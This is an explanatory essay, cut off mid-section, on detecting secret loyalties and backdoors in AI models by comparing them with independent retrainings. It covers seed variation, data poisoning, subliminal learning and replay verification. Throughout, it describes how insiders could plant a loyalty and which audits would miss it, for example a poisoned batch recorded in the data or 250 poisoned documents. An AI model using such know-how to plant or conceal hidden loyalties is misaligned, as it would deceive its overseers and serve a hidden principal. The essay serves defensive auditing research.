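# Comparing a deployed AI model with an independent retraining: what random-seed variation hides

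## What the comparison is for, and why two honest training runs differ

Comparing a deployed AI model with an independent retraining is a proposed way to find out whether somebody tampered with the model during its training. A second team trains the model again, and auditors give the same inputs to the deployed model (the original model) and the second team's model (the reproduction), then look for differences in behaviour. Because of how training works, even two honest runs of the same recipe produce models that behave differently, so a difference does not by itself show tampering.

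### Training runs and the seed

A language model is a program built around a very large collection of numbers, its weights. Given some text, the program computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A training run sets the weights. It starts from random weights, which give useless predictions. The training program then takes a batch of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this with new batches for many thousands of steps.

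Developers train models in stages. The long, expensive stage is pretraining, which uses an enormous body of web pages, books and code to produce a model that is good at continuing text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with far less material, such as sample conversations and human ratings of answers, and turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Many developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

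The randomness in training comes from a seed, a single number from which a fixed algorithm computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In pretraining, the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the batches. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the model's internal units at each step so that the model does not come to depend on any one of them. The seed then also determines which units are switched off at each step. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so its seed mostly determines the data order, the dropout and the starting values of any newly added parts. Teams choose seeds arbitrarily, typing in 42 or 1234 with no reason to think one is better than the other.

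Using the same seed twice does not guarantee the same model, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the last 4 disappears the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the discrepancies are tiny. But they split each sum among many units working in parallel, and the order of addition can change with the type of chip, the software version, or from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a small discrepancy early on affects every later step.

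In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) study how to catch a dishonest training service. They assume that such a service cannot promise to repeat a run exactly, or can do so only at a high cost. They also point out that a service has an opportunity to insert a backdoor when nobody expects it to reproduce its own results.

### Secret loyalties and who could plant one

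The comparison is meant to find a kind of tampering called a secret loyalty. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) apply the term to a model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, the principal, could be a hostile state, an AI company executive or some other powerful party. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the same threat, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

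Intent matters for the comparison. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Behaviour like that can arise even when everyone follows the training recipe honestly. A second team following the same recipe would then probably produce a model with the same behaviour, so the comparison would show no difference there.

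A loyalty's activation condition is the set of circumstances in which it affects what the model does. It can be as narrow as a password or so broad that the model checks every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The resulting actions can also range from one fixed act to whatever the model judges most useful. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted loyalties in openly available models in order to study them. The principal was a specific politician. The activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would benefit that politician, and the model was trained to respond by encouraging the user to act on them. In other conversations, it was supposed to behave like a standard helpful assistant.

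Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, see the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger. A senior executive may hold, or simply demand, the permissions needed to change a model. Once AI systems do most of the development work, a chief executive could direct them to build a loyalty into the next generation without any other human knowing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think foreign states are the most likely attackers and insiders are only moderately likely. Among insiders, they worry about executives, who can override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need, and about junior researchers and engineers, who handle the data and weights every day and attract less notice.

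An outsider can try to poison pretraining data by planting text on the public web and hoping that the developer collects it. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so poisoning them usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet these data less strictly. A loyalty inserted later also has less training to survive. The LessWrong essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical year-long run in which an attacker inserts a loyalty in month nine, leaving three months of legitimate training that could remove it. The best time for an attacker is the very end of training, though that is hard to pin down because developers keep updating their models after release. If this is right, an insider would be more likely to insert a loyalty during fine-tuning than during pretraining.

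### Retraining as a check

In the simplest version of the check, a second team that does not answer to the suspected insider receives the data, code and settings that the developer says it used, and follows this recipe to train a reproduction. Auditors then give the original and the reproduction the same prompts and compare their answers, or the probabilities behind those answers. If an insider added something to the original run that is not in the official recipe, the reproduction will lack it, and the two models should respond differently wherever the loyalty is active. The auditors don't need to know what a loyalty looks like inside a model, but they do need prompts that reveal it.

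The comparison is based on behaviour because comparing the weights number by number would not work for runs that start from different seeds. Two models can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so weights in the same position can be unrelated.

The check relies on a distinction between a model and the procedure that produced it. A model is a particular file of numbers. The procedure is everything a team does to train a predictor and validate it, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Auditors might read every line of code and every training document, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the file on the company's servers came from that code and those documents. Banerjee and Aarne describe a crude form of this problem, a "model swap", in which an attacker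 trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one.

Davidson and colleagues recommend taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training, a short code computed from the file that would reveal any later change. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the weights when it was taken. Retraining is attractive because it would let someone run the training procedure again and compare the result with the original model.

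Published research agendas on secret loyalties do not propose comparing a deployed model with an independent retraining. Forethought's summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues lists five directions: building models with planted loyalties for study, benchmarking existing defences, testing which attacks are feasible, finding out whether safety classifiers can carry a backdoor, and detecting or removing a loyalty after training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) concentrates on tamper-proof records of training data, audits of the finished model, and contests between a team that plants a loyalty and a team that hunts for it. In one of its smaller suggestions, the defenders would train a smaller model to imitate the suspect one, using only data without the attacker's password, and check whether the two models diverge more when the password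 is present. The smaller model learns from the suspect, though, so it is not an independent run. The safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* are audits with access to data and code, several reviewers for all code, separate teams for separate stages, and the fingerprints.

Banerjee and Aarne come closest to this comparison when they call for methods that would make training runs deterministic and replicable, so that outsiders could audit them. They note in a footnote that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from different companies check each other's work, since a single principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them. This is a sensible precaution but weak evidence about training, because models from different companies differ in data, design and house style, and any of these could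 cause a disagreement. The essay does mention retraining a model, but as a remedy after somebody has caught the attacker.

Researchers who work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular kind of input triggers, have tried the comparison. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, consider a customer who rents training from several cloud companies and does not trust all of them. The customer splits the run into short stretches and, for some of them, has every company train from the same starting weights. Honest companies return models that lie close together, while a company that has also been teaching the model a backdoor returns one that lies further away. In a test where half the companies cheated, each with its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the cheats.

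Much of that success depends on the stretches being short. Randomness accumulates with every training step, so the customer can reduce the honest variation by checking more often. After a single step, almost nothing would remain except small differences from hardware and software. An auditor who receives only a finished model can't do this and faces all the variation from a full run. Jia and colleagues also note that an attacker can, in the limit, plant a backdoor just by re-ordering clean training examples. So even the data order, which looks like the most harmless thing a seed fixes, deserves some suspicion if an insider chose it.

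Berta and colleagues study finished models. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority orders a model from a training service, as a mystery shopper would. The authority has also trained a pool of its own models on the same data with different seeds, by default 14 clean ones and 14 that it backdoored itself. It measures how far the delivered model is from the clean ones and uses the pool to set the largest acceptable distance. In many settings, this separated clean from poisoned models without error. The models were small image classifiers, however, and nobody will pretrain a frontier language model 14 times for an audit. But an auditor of larger models would still need to know how much honest models differ from one another before it could interpret a distance.

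### Many models with the same test score

Developers tolerate a procedure that gives a different model each time because the models usually look the same on the developers' own tests. D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying condition underspecification.

Their definition starts from the idea of risk. Write f for a predictor, meaning any function from inputs to outputs, and R(f) for its risk, the average size of its errors on the kind of data it was trained for (its training distribution). A developer cannot compute R(f) exactly and estimates it on held-out data, examples of the same kind that the training run never used. Now collect all the predictors whose risk is nearly as low as the procedure can get. With a small tolerance ε, this set is

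F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest achievable risk. A procedure is underspecified when it can return many different members of F*. Which member it does return depends on arbitrary details such as the seed, and the held-out data give no grounds for preferring one to another. On other kinds of input the members of F* may behave very differently, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with examples from medical imaging, language processing and several other fields.

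Underspecification is a separate problem from training on the wrong data. Data that do not match the job will produce bad models every time, whereas an underspecified procedure may produce a good model in one run and a bad one in the next, with equal scores. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account of the same work, notes that behaviour in deployment can vary "even between training runs" after developers have dealt with the better-known causes of failure.

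A system with more unknowns than equations has the same structure. For example, (5, 5), (7, 3) and (4, 6) all solve x + y = 10, so they all pass a test that checks only x + y, even though their values of x − y are 0, 4 and −2.

A tiny training run shows where those values come from. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the error (x + y − 10)². The error depends only on the sum, so every step moves x and y by the same amount, and x − y never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (5, 5), one that starts at (3, −1) ends at (7, 3), and one that starts at (1, 3) ends at (4, 6). Training brings x + y to 10 each time but leaves x − y at its random starting value. Real models are far more complicated, and training does shape much of their behaviour outside the test, but some of that behaviour still depends on the random start in the same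 way.

Suppose that x − y measures how favourably a model treats some politician, and that an insider who wants a high value secretly steers the original model to (8, 2). The sum is still 10, so the developer's test doesn't detect the change. A second team retrains honestly and gets (5, 5). The two models differ by 6 on x − y, but so do the honest runs that ended at (7, 3) and (4, 6), so no one can tell from this difference alone whether tampering or chance caused it.

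## Choosing what the second run shares with the first

The second team in that example began from a new random start, but it could have copied the original's. Suppose the developer's records give a start at (0, 0), and anyone who honestly repeats the run from there ends at (5, 5). A deployed model at (8, 2) then cannot have come from the recorded recipe. When two runs share a start, a difference of 6 is strong evidence of tampering. So the second team has to decide before training how much of the original run to copy.

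### Replays, reseeded runs and rebuilds

In a replay, the second team copies as much of the original run as possible, using the same data in the same order, with the same seed, settings and software. An honest replay should end with the same weights as the original, within a small tolerance for rounding. Auditors can therefore compare the weights directly, without guessing which prompts would activate a loyalty. A replay exposes any departure from the records, even one extra training step that an insider ran and did not log.

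A reseeded run keeps the data and the recipe but uses a new seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. An honest reseeded run should get about the same test scores as the original, but the two will answer some prompts differently. The seed spread is how far a given behaviour varies among honest runs that differ only in their seed. The comparison can reveal tampering only if it pushes the original's behaviour outside this range. A team might still prefer a reseeded run because the developer did not keep the exact software, or because an insider may have chosen the original seed.

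In a rebuild, the second team also gathers its own data and writes its own code, working from a general description of the model. An honest rebuild should have similar abilities but will probably differ from the original in tone, knowledge and what it refuses to do. Some of these innocent differences can look like tampering. But a rebuild is the only one of these options that can leave out something an insider put into the developer's data or code.

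The table shows what each option reveals about three kinds of tampering. For reseeded runs and rebuilds, "exposed" applies only if the auditors also find prompts that meet the activation condition.

| | Replay | Reseeded run | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Data, data order, seed, settings, software | Data, settings, software | Only the general design and purpose |
| Honest result | Same weights, apart from rounding | Similar scores, behaviour within the seed spread | Similar abilities, with wider differences in behaviour |
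| An unrecorded extra training step | Exposed | Exposed if its effect exceeds the seed spread | Exposed if its effect exceeds the wider honest difference |
| Poisoned examples in the recorded data | Missed, because the replay learns from them too | Usually missed, for the same reason | Exposed if their effect exceeds the wider honest difference |
| Poison in public web text | Missed | Usually missed | Usually missed if the second team collects the same pages |

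Sharing more of the original run makes untampered models more alike, so smaller amounts of tampering become detectable. But any tampering in the shared material affects the second run too. Suppose an insider adds an example to the two-weight model's data that pulls x − y towards 6. The error becomes (x + y − 10)² + (x − y − 6)², which is zero only at (8, 2). Every run on these data ends there, whatever its seed, so the two models show no difference. A team that gathers its own data avoids the poisoned example and might end at (5, 5). The models then differ, but without that example x − y again depends on the random start, so a gap of 6 could be chance.

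### How little poison the shared data need

An implant can come from a very small part of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, pretrained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

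If each poisoned document were 1,000 tokens long, all 250 would make up about a millionth of the largest training set. An auditor who read 10,000 random documents from that set would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing one of them. A reseeded run would shuffle the 250 documents into new positions but still train on all of them. Since the same number worked across such different models, a new seed is unlikely to stop the backdoor from forming.

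Gathering new data does not always help either. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public GitHub repositories. The text reached the training data of DeepSeek R1 and let users get around its safety guardrails. A second team building a comparable model would also want code from GitHub and could easily collect the same files. The team could use a copy of the web from before the suspected attack, but its model would then lack recent knowledge, which would be another difference from the original.

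A rebuild works better against an insider who poisons private fine-tuning data, because the second team never receives those examples. The team can get this benefit without rebuilding everything if it starts from the developer's pretrained model and writes only the fine-tuning data anew. Sharing the pretrained model also makes honest runs differ less, but anything hidden in the pretrained weights passes into both models.

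### Repeating the run exactly

Replays avoid the problem of seed spread but are hard to carry out on different hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained with the same seed, data order and software version on three types of NVIDIA chip and got three different models. Rounding errors first appear in a number's last digits, so in their solution the original trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round off the extra ones after each layer's computation. This removes most discrepancies but fails near a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, which makes a tiny discrepancy large. The original trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor's program rounds them the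 same way.

With this log, the replays matched exactly for every pair of chips. Srivastava and her colleagues tested an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million weights, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The auditor's program had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the original trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. GPT-2's log took up about 20 megabytes per step.

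They also measured how far apart the models would end up without the log. Over ten pairs of models, changing the data order moved the weights 133.2 units apart on average, while changing the chip moved them only 1.1. The distance between the models' outputs was 5.3 when the data order changed and 0.26 when the chip changed. So even an imperfect replay changed the outputs only about a twentieth as much as reshuffling the data did.

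A replay can also show when the tampering happened. Both parties save a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights at regular points in training. If the final hashes differ, they compare the ones from halfway through. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half of training, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the interval, and 20 comparisons are enough to search a million saved points. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training between two consecutive saved points to see who is right.

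An insider could still choose a seed whose data order plants a backdoor, and a replay with the same seed would repeat that order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes using a public formula to compute the seed from the training data. An insider could then get a different random order by changing as little as a comma in the data, but could not design the order.

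Replaying a whole run also takes about as much computing power as the original. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They propose lighter checks, some of which add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Models briefly memorise examples they have just been trained on, so one check tests whether each saved version of the model has memorised the data that the developer says came right before it. Choi and colleagues concede that a light check will almost certainly miss a false record that is wrong about only a few data points. This is a problem here because 250 documents are very few in a pretraining set.

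Another way to save money is to repeat only part of each training step. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, designed to guard against insiders. After every step, the trainer gives the auditor the new weights and states which batch of data produced them. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights, repeats the step for the model's last layer only, and compares the results. The check takes about a third as long as the full step, because most of the computation goes into working out how the other layers should change.

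Their experiments also tested how much a single poisoned training step can change a model. They trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights for one step on a batch in which a quarter of the examples taught them to refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. Afterwards, the models refused between 69% and 88% of such requests, compared with at most 2.5% after a clean step. Ordinary testing would catch these crude backdoors, because the models also refused 14% to 46% of requests without the trigger. A more careful insider might spread the change over many steps. The check could catch those too, but only if the insider lied about the data. If the records include the poisoned batch, the auditor's model learns the same behavior as the trainer's when the step is repeated, so comparing the two won't reveal the backdoor.

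Jia and colleagues' method combines replay with reseeding: several companies repeat the same short stretches of training, each with its own seed. Its 99.6% success rate came from a simulation in which eight honest and eight dishonest companies trained image classifiers, in stretches of about 2,000 steps for one of the datasets. The customer compares the models' behavior rather than their weights, because an attacker can deliberately keep a backdoored model's weights close to those of a clean one.

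This approach works only if the customer checks the stretch that contains the attack. Suppose an attacker needs one step to plant a backdoor. If the customer checks m stretches of k steps each in a run of T steps, the chance of checking the right one is m × k / T. In an example from Jia and colleagues, checking 9 of a run's 45 stretches gives a 20% chance. With three companies, two have to repeat each checked stretch, which adds 18 stretches of training, or 40% of the original run. The method also assumes that the dishonest companies do not work together.

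All these experiments used small models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify the training of much larger ones. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the model's architecture, its data and its starting weights. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while devices on the network independently recorded the traffic between computers. An auditor could then pick steps at random and demand a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the procedure the developer had committed to produced those results, but does not reveal the data or the weights.

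The design needs training that repeats bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that enforcing this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights spread over eight chips. They estimate a total overhead of about 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion weights, and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. So far the design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning after pretraining, where a model learns from scores for its answers. This gap is serious if insiders are more likely to tamper with post-training, although every later stage depends on a clean pretrained model.

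Software engineers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into the machine code that computers run. A tampered compiler can insert a backdoor into whatever it compiles, including new versions of itself, even when its own source code is clean. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling checks for this with a second, unrelated compiler. An auditor uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. The first result may differ from the suspect compiler in its machine code, but it should do the same job, so the second result should be identical to the suspect compiler if that compiler is untampered.

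This works because compilation is deterministic, so two untampered compilers built from the same source code give identical output. The second round removes the differences that the unrelated compiler introduced, which gives the auditor both independence and an exact match. Training has no such second round, so the auditor must choose between a replay, which matches exactly but depends on the original's data and software, and a rebuild, which is independent but never matches exactly. Wheeler's method checks a program against its source code, so it would not detect a backdoor written into that source code, just as a replay does not detect poison in the recorded data.

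### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can carry traits that a reader would not notice. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait produces data that seems unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on that data. An insider could poison the fine-tuning data by having a model with a secret loyalty write some of it. Every example in the records might look harmless, and whether a reproduction picked up the loyalty could depend on its starting weights.

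In the first experiments on the effect, a teacher model passed its preference for owls to students built from the same pretrained model, but not to students built from a different one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The student then picks up some of the teacher's other behaviour. There is no reason to expect this side effect when the starting weights differ.

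Backdoors can also pass from model to model this way, which makes the effect more relevant to secret loyalties. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students, built from the same pretrained model, on number sequences from this teacher and on the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The backdoor still passed to a student trained on the numbers alone, but that student needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000 and reached 17% at best.

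The comparison depends heavily on which stage of training the second team reseeds. If it reseeds only fine-tuning, the reproduction starts from the original's pretrained weights and will probably acquire the hidden trait too. If it reseeds pretraining, the reproduction may lack most of the trait, leaving a difference that auditors could find.

Tang and colleagues tested how much survives, using 160-million-weight versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on these sequences under many different settings. They then compared each student's probability of naming that animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose probability was higher than every control's, and the typical gain among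 those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A reseeded pretraining run, which corresponds to the last row, would usually lose nearly all of the preference, though one student in this group gained 61 points. The contrast was weaker in OLMo, another family of open models. With the same pretrained model, 86% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 9.6 points. With new starting weights and the same collection of pretraining text, those figures fell to 48% and 3.4 points.

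Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had not used different seeds to set those weights, so the researchers had to train replacements. A second team that wants a reseeded run should check that its new seed took effect.

Later experiments found some transfer even between models from different companies. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model from Alibaba, prompted to love cats, wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student built from the same Qwen model named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of its answers, and one built from Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Not every trait transfers between companies' models. Dubiński and colleagues improved a Qwen model's letter counting by training it on another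 Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions, but the same method did not improve Nvidia's Nemotron.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the weaker transfer. A steering vector is a pattern that produces a particular trait when added to a model's internal activity. In tests with ten traits, steering vectors helped predict text from the model they came from most reliably, and text from other models less reliably. This suggests that part of the hidden signal depends on details specific to one model.

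Ordinary prose carries traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the teacher responds to a broad range of prompts. Prose about many subjects contains associations that most language models learn, so a student can pick up the trait without sharing the teacher's starting weights. Fine-tuning data resemble such prose much more than they resemble lists of numbers. A reseeded run, or even a model from another family, could therefore learn a loyalty that a disloyal teacher had spread through the developer's sample conversations.

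Reseeding offers even less protection when the student learns directly from the teacher's probabilities. In one common method, the student writes some text, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. When Tang and colleagues used this method, every Pythia student moved towards the teacher's favourite animal, including those with new starting weights and a new data order. Students built from the teacher's pretrained model did not consistently move further than the others. A second team following such a recipe would have to use the developer's teacher model and data, so a disloyal teacher would train both the original and the reproduction.

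## Equal test scores, different behaviour: underspecification and fine-tuning seeds

Once a second team has chosen a reseeded run, the auditors need to know how much two honest runs would differ. As in the two-weight example, honest runs of real models agree closely on inputs that resemble their training data but can disagree widely on inputs that the training data hardly cover.

### Fifty image classifiers

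In a classic demonstration that first appeared in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fifty times, changing only the seed. The training data was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. On ImageNet's own test images, the models gave the right label 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Standard deviation is a common measure of how much results vary between seeds. If results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

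The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that ordinary test data do not. In one, they pixelated the images. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 24 times its value on the ordinary images.

Suppose an auditor finds a 5-point gap between an original model and its reproduction. The difference between two runs that differ only in random seed has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, which is about 0.14 points on the ordinary images and 3.4 points on the pixelated ones. A 5-point gap would practically never happen by chance on the ordinary images, but about one such pair in seven would differ by at least that much on the pixelated ones.

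Two models can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Pairs of these classifiers gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects taken from odd angles and in unexpected places. An auditor who counted differing answers would find thousands between two honestly trained models, even on ImageNet.

An auditor also can't predict a model's stress-test result from its ordinary test score. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak rank correlations between the two, so the models that did best on ordinary images were not reliably the ones that did best on altered images. If the correlation were strong, an auditor could predict each model's stress-test result from its test score and examine only the remaining variation. For a correlation of r, the standard deviation of that remaining variation is √(1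 − r²) times that of the stress-test results. A correlation of 0.9 would shrink the 2.4 points to about 1.0, but a correlation of 0.2 would leave 2.35. The weak correlation also means that it doesn't help much to train several reproductions and keep the one whose test score is closest to the original's, since its behaviour elsewhere could still be anywhere in the seed spread.

### How much of the variation is chance

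Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, raised a good objection to reading much into differences between runs, arguing that most of the variation in ordinary test scores is sampling noise from the limited number of examples in a test. Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so almost none of their advantage carried over to other images.

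The explanation is that the models' errors on different images are almost independent of each other. In one example, 36.2% of the runs recognised one image and 60.7% recognised another. If the two successes had nothing to do with each other, 21.97% of runs should have recognised both, and 21.83% did. Each run's test score is then like the result of many separate coin flips, one per image. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, and the test has n images, these flips alone give the scores a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of

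(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Suppose a test has 1,000 images. Every run gets 800 right and has an independent, even chance of getting each of the other 200 right. The average score is 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.07 points. If scores vary more than this calculation predicts, the excess comes from real differences between the runs, which a longer test would not remove.

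Jordan used this to separate the two parts. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the observed standard deviation was 0.15 points, but the genuine part was only 0.033 points. Jordan then trained a thousand classifiers on ImageNet and estimated the genuine part on five sets of test images.

| Test images | Genuine standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
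| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

So the objection holds only for images like the training data. Jordan estimates that a set of fifty runs will, on average, include a pair whose true accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch differ by more than one percentage point.

The results of D'Amour and colleagues are consistent with this. They used a permutation test to check whether some of their fifty models were systematically better than others. They repeatedly shuffled the answers to each image among the models, recomputed every model's accuracy, and counted how often the shuffled accuracies differed as much as the real ones. For ImageNet, p = 0.203, so chance alone would produce differences this large about 20% of the time. For ObjectNet, p = 0.002, or once in 500. The researchers call these figures descriptive,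 so they are not a formal proof, but the results from Jordan's thousand models suggest the same thing.

ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so at the 19.7% accuracy on pixelated images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most roughly 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 13 times as large.

An auditor can remove most of the honest variation on ordinary inputs by averaging over more prompts, so even a small shift in the average could be evidence of tampering. On unusual inputs, more prompts help only up to a point, because averaging does not remove the genuine differences between runs. A secret loyalty with a narrow activation condition is more likely to appear on unusual inputs.

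Jordan also found that a model's result on one unusual test barely predicts its result on another. Across the five image sets, a run's accuracy on one set explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on another. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which share a style, at 14%. An auditor therefore has to measure the spread across seeds separately for each kind of behaviour.

### Language models that learn different rules

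D'Amour and colleagues ran similar experiments with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers usually fine-tuned for one narrow task at a time. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model twenty times per task. One task was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All hundred models fine-tuned for MNLI scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on it.

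For another task, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. They then tested whether it linked occupations to gender, for example by treating a sentence about a nurse as closer to one about a woman than to one about a man. The training neither required nor discouraged such links. Depending on the seeds, the correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from a weak 0.3 to a fairly strong 0.7.

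This is probably the closest of these older results to the problem of secret loyalties, because it concerns a slant towards certain people that the ordinary test doesn't measure. If an original model showed a correlation of 0.7 and its reproduction 0.3, an auditor might suspect that somebody had added the stereotype on purpose, even though both models could have been trained honestly.

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen had found an even larger spread without changing the pretrained model (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI a hundred times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into one of the three answers. The hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

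The researchers then used HANS, a stress test for shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This roughly fits "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn" and "Severn said the people were not welcome there", but fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions where the subject and object were swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The worst models had apparently learned to apply the shortcut every time.

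The shortcut rarely produces wrong answers on MNLI, so training does little to discourage it. The models' accuracy was fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of HANS questions, but ranged from 5% to 55% on the sixth, which was designed to make the shortcut fail.

Later work suggests that the hundred models belong to two distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that models relying on the shortcut and models using grammar lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights. Paths along which the error stays low connect models within each region, but no such path connects the two regions.

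Groups like these can mislead an auditor who has only a few reproductions. If a fifth of honest runs fall in the rarer group, all five of an auditor's reproductions would fall outside it about a third of the time. An honest original from that group would then look like an outlier.

### Starting weights, data order and the choice of seed

A fine-tuning seed controls several things, including the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) varied these two separately in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, trying every combination of a set of starting weights and a set of data orders. The final layer holds only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

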